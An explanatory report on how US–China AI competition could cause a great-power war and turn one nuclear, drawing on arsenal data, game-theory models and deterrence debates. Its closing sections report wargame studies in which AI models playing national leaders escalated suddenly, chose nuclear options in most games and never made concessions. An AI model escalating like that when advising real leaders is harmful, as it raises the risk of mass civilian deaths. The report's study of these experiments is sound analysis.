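# Death tolls of a great-power war brought on by AI competition

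## The kinds of war considered and where AI enters

A great-power war is direct fighting between the forces of the most powerful states, which today means chiefly the United States, China and Russia. The last one on a world scale ended in 1945. Since then the three have built nuclear arsenals, and more recently the United States and China have begun to compete over advanced artificial intelligence. That competition could help start a war between them or turn a war already under way nuclear. Published estimates of deaths in a great-power war range from thousands to billions, in large part because they describe different wars.

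Four outcomes cover most of the range. In a *conventional war*, nobody explodes a nuclear weapon, however large the fighting becomes. *Limited nuclear use* means that one or a few nuclear weapons explode and then both sides stop. For example, one side might hit a naval base with a single warhead before a ceasefire. A *US–China exchange* is a nuclear war between those two states in which hundreds of warheads explode. A *general nuclear war* involves both Russia and the United States, and thousands of warheads explode.

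These lines are conventions, and a real war could fall between them. Thirty explosions, for example, would be too many for limited use and too few for an exchange. Limited use requires both sides to stop, which would be hard to achieve. On the day of the first explosion, nobody would know whether it was limited use or the start of something far worse.

Conventional and nuclear war are also harder to separate than they seem, because several states build missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. One is China's DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 kilometres. If American forces destroyed DF-26 launchers to protect their ships, Beijing might interpret the strike as an attack on its nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), call this entanglement and list it among the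 ways a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it. But when India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions in May 2025, both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

### Yield, targets and second strikes

A warhead's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and most of China's newer intercontinental missiles carry a warhead of roughly 425, or 28 times as much. The distance at which the blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 425-kiloton warhead flattens only about nine times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Pentagon thinks China is probably also pursuing yields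 below 10 kilotons for its most precise regional missiles. A government might choose weapons of that size for limited use, hoping that the other side would distinguish them from larger ones.

The death toll depends at least as much on where the warheads land as on how big they are. Military planners distinguish between striking an enemy's cities and striking its nuclear forces, above all missiles in silos, which are hardened concrete shafts in the ground, usually far from any large town. To destroy a silo, an attacker explodes a warhead at or near the ground, which throws up tonnes of earth that come down as radioactive fallout, sometimes hundreds of kilometres downwind. Over a city, the attacker would more likely explode the warhead in the air, where blast and heat reach further. That kills far more people immediately and sets fires whose smoke can affect the climate. Two hundred warheads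 on silo fields in the deserts of north-western China would therefore have very different effects from two hundred on China's coastal cities, although both would count as a US–China exchange. In practice, the two kinds of strike overlap, because ports, airfields and command centres are often in or beside cities.

A second-strike force is the set of nuclear weapons a state could still fire after an enemy attacked first. Submarines at sea are the standard example, and missiles on trucks that keep moving are another. While both sides have such a force, neither can expect to escape retaliation by shooting first, which is the main reason to think nuclear-armed states can face each other for decades without a nuclear war. Kristensen and Korda suggest that wanting to keep this force safe is perhaps the most important motive for the current round of nuclear modernization.

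Missiles in silos are the vulnerable part of a nuclear arsenal because a single missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy as many as ten of them. Leaders who believe an attack is on its way therefore have a reason to launch before it arrives. Russia and the United States have given this reason for decades for keeping missiles on high alert, and China is now developing a similar posture.

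### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated. Russia and the United States hold about 86 percent of them.

| | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
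|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| All nine states | about 4,012 | about 9,745 | about 12,187 |

SIPRI publishes the same totals, but they are not an independent check because Kristensen and Korda produce both sets. All of the figures are estimates, and in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, slightly above their number. The Chinese figure is less certain because Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos. As much as a quarter of the Chinese arsenal in the table therefore depends on an inference about the warheads China has made for missiles it is still fielding.

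The states also differ in how quickly they could use their warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China stores almost all of its warheads separately from its missiles, so a war that began with little warning might involve far fewer than 620 Chinese warheads, and an American attack on the storage sites could reduce the number further. China therefore has a reason to move warheads to its launchers early in a crisis. American intelligence would probably notice this and might take it for preparation to fire.

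China's nuclear arsenal is growing, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. American forecasts of its size have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's own figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the current forecast appears simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 to 2030, although the Pentagon reported in 2025 that production had slowed. Kristensen and colleagues consider the projected growth feasible, but it depends on how many silos China builds and fills, how many warheads each missile carries and how much fissile material China produces. Even the highest recent projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half of today's American stockpile. Still, an estimate of deaths in a US–China exchange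 based on China's 2026 arsenal may be too low for a war in the 2030s.

No treaty now limits how many warheads any of the three may hold. New START, the last treaty to limit the United States and Russia, allowed each 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The United States had already left the treaties on missile defences in 2002 and intermediate-range missiles in 2019. After New START expired, Russian officials said they would keep to its limits as long as the United States did. President Trump had turned down a similar offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and no negotiations have begun. Both countries could deploy more warheads without building new weapons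 by loading reserve warheads onto existing missiles.

What survives is thinner:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in force, with 191 parties. It bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons and commits the five recognized nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, but it sets no ceiling on their arsenals. The latest conference to review it ended in May 2026 without an agreed text, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).
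- A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect in 1963, as the U.S. Department of Defense lists it. China never joined.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which would cover underground tests as well, has never entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) recounts.
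- Russia says that it remains committed to notifying the United States of missile launches and to keeping crisis communications open, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. Habits of this kind are weaker between Washington and Beijing: China reportedly gave little notice before it test-fired a submarine missile in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. The three-way meeting was unprecedented, and Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will talk. The talks may produce results, but for now each government decides the size of its own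 arsenal.

### From AI rivalry to famine

The path from competition over AI to mass death has five steps: AI rivalry, war, nuclear use, direct deaths and famine deaths. The United States and China race to build the most capable systems, and at least one comes to fear what the other will be able to do with the lead. That fear leads to fighting, either directly or by worsening a crisis over something else. One side then explodes a nuclear weapon, and the other may retaliate. Blast, heat, fire and radiation cause the direct deaths, in and near the places attacked. If enough cities burn, black smoke reaches the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and cools the climate for years. Harvests and the food trade then fail, causing the famine deaths, many of them in countries that had no part in the war.

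The chain can break at any point. Most rivalries do not lead to war, and a war between nuclear powers can stay conventional. So the probability of reaching famine is a product: the chance of a war, times the chance that such a war turns nuclear, times the chance that a nuclear war burns enough cities. If each of the three were one in ten, the result would be one in a thousand. (Those numbers are only there to show the arithmetic.)

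AI affects the early links most. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it much weaker within a few years has a motive for a preventive attack, made before the rival gains that advantage. AI could also lower the chance of war, for instance by helping each side check what the other is building, so that neither acts on a mistaken fear.

AI could make a war more likely to turn nuclear by helping one side find the submarines and mobile launchers that make up the other's second-strike force, or by leaving leaders less time to decide. But better analysis of warning data could also expose a false alarm before anyone acted on it. Kristensen and Korda say that AI now contributes to many of the systems states use to command their nuclear weapons. They say the working assumption is that it mainly supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and is not used for targeting, launch authority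 or advice in a crisis. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it because nuclear forces' current uses of AI are largely secret.

Governments have promised little about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States and China stated that humans need to control the decision to use them, but the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether either country has acted on the statement. An early draft at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also mentioned human control, but negotiators had dropped the wording by the fourth revision, and the conference adopted no text.

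Broadly, AI affects how likely a war is and which of the four outcomes it becomes much more than it affects how many people die once the outcome is fixed. Within a given outcome, AI could raise direct deaths by letting commanders hit more targets in a day. It could also lower them if greater accuracy allowed smaller warheads to replace large ones, or if it improved missile defence and evacuation. AI would not change how smoke behaves in the stratosphere, but it might help to plan crops and distribute food in the cold decade that followed, if the data centres and power grid survived. How much to blame AI for a war with several causes is a separate question.

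Even the worst of the four outcomes falls short of human extinction on the published estimates. The best-known estimate for a general nuclear war is about five billion deaths, nearly all from hunger, in a world of more than eight billion people. Such a war would be the largest disaster in human history, dozens of times deadlier than the Second World War. Anyone who ranks AI risks only by the chance of extinction would score it at zero, which is a good reason to count these deaths separately.

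The five billion figure comes from a modelled war between the United States and Russia, whereas the rivalry over AI is mainly between the United States and China. American and Russian stockpiles together hold about 8,100 warheads, 13 times as many as China has. The United States could in principle fire thousands at China, so an estimate of "some hundreds" of warheads for a US–China exchange assumes American restraint as well as a small Chinese arsenal. That assumption is reasonable, since the United States would want to keep much of its force back to deter Russia.

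Russia would almost certainly have to join an AI-driven war for it to kill five billion people. It might enter on China's side, or it might detect American land-based missiles flying over its territory toward China and think they were aimed at Russia. Anyone estimating the risk of five billion deaths from a war over AI therefore has to multiply the probability of the war by the probability that Russia would join it.

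## How competition over AI could start a war

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is always some deal that would leave two governments better off than a war. A common explanation for why they sometimes fail to reach one is that each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve, but *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that war can also break out when neither does. When power shifts quickly, the state that is gaining cannot credibly promise to treat the other well once it is stronger, and the state that is losing ground may prefer to fight while it can still win. Most published arguments that an AI race could cause a war depend on this logic of preventive attack.

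In an example with invented numbers, two states share something worth 100 in each of two periods. A war now would give the winner everything in both periods, but each side would lose 20 by fighting. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance by the second period.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 20, which is 120. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the full 100 in the first period. In the second period, a war would be worth 10% of 100, minus 20, or −10, to the declining state. It could no longer credibly threaten to fight, so the rising state could keep the whole second 100. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, so it attacks.

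| | Declining state | Rising state | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| The best peace the declining state can count on | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A split that both would prefer to war | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Both states would do better with the split in the last row than by fighting, but the declining state would have to receive 30 of its 130 in the second period, when the rising state would have no reason to hand it over. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states would like a guarantee against later exploitation, but both know it would be worthless.

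The result depends on the numbers. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, a war in the second period would still be worth 30 to it. The rising state would have to leave it at least that much, so peace could be worth 130 to the declining state. Peace is also better if a war now would do more than 40 in damage to each side. The damage from a nuclear war would far outweigh almost anything an attacker could gain, so a government that attacks a nuclear power for these reasons must expect the fighting to stay limited.

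### What would tempt a government to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. RAND, an American research organization, published a revised version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its framework has four variables, each with a counterpart in the example. Clark (2025) quotes and discusses them in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

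Clark thinks the risk of war depends mostly on how much leaders expect power to shift. If AGI could improve itself and change the military balance very quickly, a rival would face something like the fall from 70% to 10%. If AGI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the rival would have time to catch up, as in the version where its chances fall only to 50%.

Much also depends on how well a preventive attack would work. In the example, the war decides the competition completely, but few real attacks would. A country that lost its data centres would still have its researchers, and probably copies of its models, and could rebuild. The attacker might have started a war only to delay its rival by a year or two.

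Leaders also have to weigh the risks of attacking, including retaliation and a wider war. A potential target can make an attack harder and less useful by spreading its AI development over many hardened data centres with spare capacity, which is the main remedy Clark takes from the RAND study.

Finally, a government is more likely to attack if it thinks conflict is inevitable because a stronger rival would invade or make extreme demands. In the example, the declining state expects to keep nothing in the second period. If it expected to keep even 25, it could do better by accepting peace.

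In their RAND study, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find the danger greatest when leaders expect the leading country to quickly gain explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and then to keep its lead. Those leaders would also have to believe that force could stop the rival without setting off a general war. The conclusion is plausible because a government would rarely hold all of these beliefs at once. But leaders' beliefs about AI can change much faster than armies can.

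*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which officials could have carried out only by bypassing their usual procedures. This is weak evidence about what a president would do, because the participants did not face the consequences of their advice.

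Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that its AI would help it attack more effectively and blunt retaliation. This differs from the usual scenario, in which China attacks because the United States is about to win. If the United States gets to AGI first, it may be the more likely attacker, striking when China is about to catch up.

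### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think attacks on AI projects are much more likely than Burdette and his co-authors do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the literature on the probability of preventive conflict and the work of Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

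Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a country that built it could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by finding or disabling their nuclear forces, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would be worse off either way, so they would try to stop the project before it finished. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and could go as far as physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that governments which expect sabotage will not rush to seek dominance. To keep sabotage from escalating, they want governments to tell each other which attacks would follow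 which provocations, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Researchers at RAND have criticized this doctrine. Mazarr and two colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Mazarr restates their earlier objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to know when to strike, because AI progress has no obvious threshold. He also says that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry.

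Mazarr's objection about targets depends on how many sites an attacker would need to destroy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the arguments for and against MAIM, notes that the computing power behind advanced AI is still very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage. Governments also already use cyberattacks against each other, and these require no missiles. The objection is therefore strong against a campaign of missile strikes but weaker against milder attacks such as cyberattacks. Milder attacks also do the least lasting damage, so a government that was truly afraid might have to go further.

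The lack of a threshold is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a government monitoring its rival could miss the advance that gives the rival dominance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. The best reply is Delaney's argument that vague limits often deter. A Russian pilot does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot, but is cautious anyway. Small attacks could also show a rival where the limits are before anyone resorts to large ones. Vague limits and small attacks help with a rival that is deliberately testing the limits, but do little for one whose normal research has caused a false alarm.

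Mazarr also thinks that Hendrycks and colleagues draw the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first indefinitely. This objection seems right, and it is the most serious problem with treating MAIM as a source of stability. MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do.

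### Why governments race anyway

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply a risk of war. Americans who want to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both assumptions are right, China and Russia have a reason to attack the American project before it is finished.

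Katzke and Futerman see only three ways that rivals could avoid choosing between permanent insecurity and an attack that might escalate. Rivals might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumption that they do. The United States might hide its superintelligence project, but one of the necessary size would be almost impossible to conceal. Or rivals might believe that they can win, which requires a race so close that the United States could lose it. Katzke and Futerman think rivals might risk a limited attack, with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, because Washington would also want to avoid a full nuclear war.

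The argument is deliberately conditional, and its main premise is open to doubt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a well-informed government has much less reason to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, answers that governments act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to disarm him could still start a war.

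So why not agree to slow down? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when two countries would want to. In their model, each country develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for shared dangers such as loss of control, misuse or conflict between great powers. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other country does, when

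(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country that accelerates alone then gains an extra 16, before subtracting the shared cost, c. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and each expects 50, although each would have expected 60 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, mutual caution becomes stable, because a country that accelerated alone would do worse. But mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country that stayed cautious while its rival raced would get 14 instead of 30. Katzke and Futerman believe that the real situation is like the second case. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each government would rather hold back and races only because it expects the other to.

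Abraham and colleagues also model the two countries choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. In this version, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. When the gains from developing AGI first exceed the shared danger, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

In this model, nobody can choose to attack. War is only one of the dangers included in c, so the model explains why countries race, but explaining how racing leads to fighting requires arguments like Powell's. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds hostile moves. In his simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of new "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first make the situation even less stable.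 In both studies, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

An agreement would also need inspections. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would look different enough from civilian AI for inspectors to verify that nobody had one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are much less hopeful, because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to distinguish them. They suggest that leading states and companies first agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognizable.

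### Making an attack less attractive

Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the same collection that faster development might make relations more stable. She thinks the most dangerous time is the approach to AGI, when each government has to guess what the other has built, what it intends and when it would react. Similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period of guessing, provided governments could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Advanced AI might then help leaders predict how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade.

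Openness about AI progress would reduce the risk of war by misjudgement, but the declining state Powell describes can choose war without misjudging anything. Powell points out that Britain fought in 1939 after it had become more certain about Hitler, because it had learned that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. A clear view of American progress could likewise convince Beijing that it was about to lose. Rapid progress also leaves less time to arrange the openness that Kreps's argument needs. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who warns in the same collection that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to his timetable than to hers.

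Patell and Guest focus on the promise that Powell's rising state cannot make, and ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public pledges are weak evidence, because a government that planned to exploit its lead would make the same pledges while it waited, and it could gain far more from breaking them than it lost in reputation. A sincere government might also change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or lose office to a less sincere one. Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would be harder to reverse, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave.

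They concede that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. Real rivals are less certain, which helps a great deal. Suppose the declining state in the earlier example thinks its position has only an even chance of collapsing, and that otherwise it will keep its 70% chance of winning. It can then expect an average of 25 from the second period, so peace could be worth up to 125, compared with 120 for war. A little reassurance might therefore be enough.

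*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, proposes a strategy that relies less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to survive the transition to AGI however it goes. An attack would then achieve less, and a rival's breakthrough would shift the balance of power less. Mazarr proposes something similar but adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development.

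These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if rivals can see into a country's data centres and damage them. Resilience looks like the better choice because it does not require either side to predict the other's breaking point. But building it could still provoke an attack. If Beijing thought that American data centres would be out of reach in two years, then by Powell's logic, it would have a reason to attack them now.

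### Data centres, Taiwan and general hostility

The most direct route to war is a strike on data centres. If a government decides that its rival is close to a decisive advantage and sabotage fails to stop the work, it might turn to bombs or missiles. The target country would then have to decide how to respond to an attack on its own soil. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of the economy and to military power, so the attack might look much larger than the attacker intended. This route requires all the beliefs in the RAND framework, so it is the most specific to AI of the three and probably the least likely.

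A war over Taiwan could start with leaders holding fewer unusual beliefs. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI race, but Taiwan is now central to AI chip production. An invasion or blockade could cut off the chips American AI companies depend on. China would lose less, since American export controls already limit its access to the best chips. A Chinese government that feared falling behind might see the damage to American AI companies as a benefit of a war it was already considering. The United States would also have another reason to defend the island. American and Chinese forces would probably fight each other directly early on, with heavy casualties even if the war stayed conventional.

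Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home. That would reduce what China could gain by damaging Taiwan's plants, but it would also weaken one American reason to protect Taiwan, so its effect on the probability of war is unclear. Fighting over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on data centres. Delaney thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were at war.

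The race could also make the two countries more hostile, so that a crisis over something else ends in war. This could happen even if nobody believes in superintelligence. Each side sees the other's investments as preparation for a fight and responds with its own. Private companies can add to the suspicion. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Powell describes how a state may decide to fight because paying forever for the forces that deter its rival would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A long and expensive AI race could bring governments closer to that point.

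This third route may be the most important, because the United States and China already have many disputes. It is also the hardest to study. If their navy ships collided in the South China Sea and neither government backed down, historians could argue for decades about how much the AI race contributed to the war.

### The rivalry in late 2026

American companies have the strongest public AI models in December 2026, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. With a gap of that size, China can still hope to catch up, so it has little reason for a desperate attack. That could change if AI sped up its own development so much that a lead of a few months became decisive.

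When Mazarr surveyed the two governments' views earlier in the year, neither seemed to expect a sudden defeat. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials suggested that they saw a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These views make a preventive attack less likely for now, but they also mean that Beijing could be taken by surprise and have to reconsider quickly.

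Diplomacy has gone further on nuclear weapons than on AI itself. The talks agreed in Shenzhen are about nuclear risks, and the 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons neither limits how fast the two countries develop AI nor protects their data centres. Better communication about nuclear risks might still stop a crisis over AI from becoming a war.

None of these authors estimates how many people would die in a war over AI or gives a numerical probability of one. Burdette and Demelash say only that the probability is low. Delaney comes closest, but he estimates the odds that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months,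 and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%.

The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China's sabotage succeeds in causing the delay and the United States refuses to back down. War is more likely in that case than in any other, but 17% is not the probability of war, because the sabotage could consist entirely of cyberattacks and the United States could respond by moving its AI development into better-protected data centres instead of using military force.

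## How AI could turn a crisis or a conventional war nuclear

Fighting between the United States and China would turn nuclear only if someone with the authority to launch nuclear weapons decided to do so. AI could affect that decision by falsely warning of an attack, giving leaders and their staffs bad advice, leaving them less time to think, or helping an enemy find the weapons they are counting on for retaliation. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the evidence comes from near misses, simulated crises and arguments about engineering.

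In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and the forecasting site Metaculus published forecasts about neural networks in nuclear command systems, which are now out of date. According to Kristensen and Korda, AI already has supporting roles in many nuclear command systems, although outsiders do not know how much officers rely on it.

### False alarms

In a nuclear warning system, satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, radars track whatever rises above the horizon, computers combine the signals, and officers decide whether to tell the head of state. AI would probably help most with combining the signals. If it misclassified something harmless as a launch and the officers believed the warning, a leader might order retaliation before the supposed missiles were due to arrive.

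In 1983 a Soviet warning computer showed Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, five missiles heading for his country. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians could not find the missiles on their radar screens or telescopes, and Petrov could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. He correctly reported a false alarm. AI could apply the same test only if its designers had thought of it or it had learned something similar. Designers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train it on simulated ones. An enemy could also feed the AI misleading data.

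More accurate warning software might not reduce the danger, because officers may come to trust it and miss more of its false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces one false alarm every 10 years and that officers recognize 99 out of 100 as false. A false alarm then reaches the head of state once every 1,000 years on average. If AI cuts false alarms to one every 100 years, but officers recognize only 80 out of 100, one reaches the head of state every 500 years, or twice as often.

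Officers might also stay alert, in which case AI would make everyone safer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that predictions of greater nuclear danger generally rest on strong negative assumptions. Governments that understand the risks might become more careful about where they use algorithms, including in early warning. There is too little evidence to say which effect will be larger. AI is probably safest as an extra check on a warning, and most dangerous when it replaces a person who, like Petrov, judges whether the warning is real.

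### Advice from AI systems

Staff officers could use a language model to summarize intelligence, predict a rival's next move or draft options for a president. If the model tends to suggest escalation, it might add a nuclear threat that the staff would not have included, or make one seem more normal than it should. If the president makes the threat and the rival answers with another, one of them eventually has to fire or back down.

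*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two early experiments that put AI models in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

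In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

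On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Neither was shown what the other was choosing. They had 30 options, and Payne gave each one a number that the models were not shown. Returning to pre-crisis positions was 0, a full-scale conventional assault was 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. To imitate accidents, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear choice with one up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

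| | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Games in which it reached 450 or above | Games in which it reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

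The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game outright. If a deadline came first, the side with more territory won. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, threatening to destroy cities earned no more than a lesser nuclear threat. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for dead civilians. One briefing also told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

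No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which is not very surprising under these rules. The differences between models are more informative, because all of them played by the same rules. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 or above in every game. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure caused the change. Still, a model that seems restrained in one test could be aggressive in another, which matters to anyone deciding whether a staff should use it.

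### What the 95% figure means

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling in its headline but quotes Payne as saying that there was tactical nuclear use in 95% of games.

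Payne's paper reports in one place that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and in another that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. It defines tactical nuclear use as any option numbered 450 or above, which is too broad because options 850 and 950 are threats. Under the rules, these threats had their full effect on territory only if somebody had already used a nuclear weapon in that game. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made one of these threats without the full effect. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to use a nuclear weapon, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

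That is still most of the games, but a single choice by either side was enough for a game to count. The models made about 650 choices in total, and Payne's counts imply that at most about 70 were at 450 or above.

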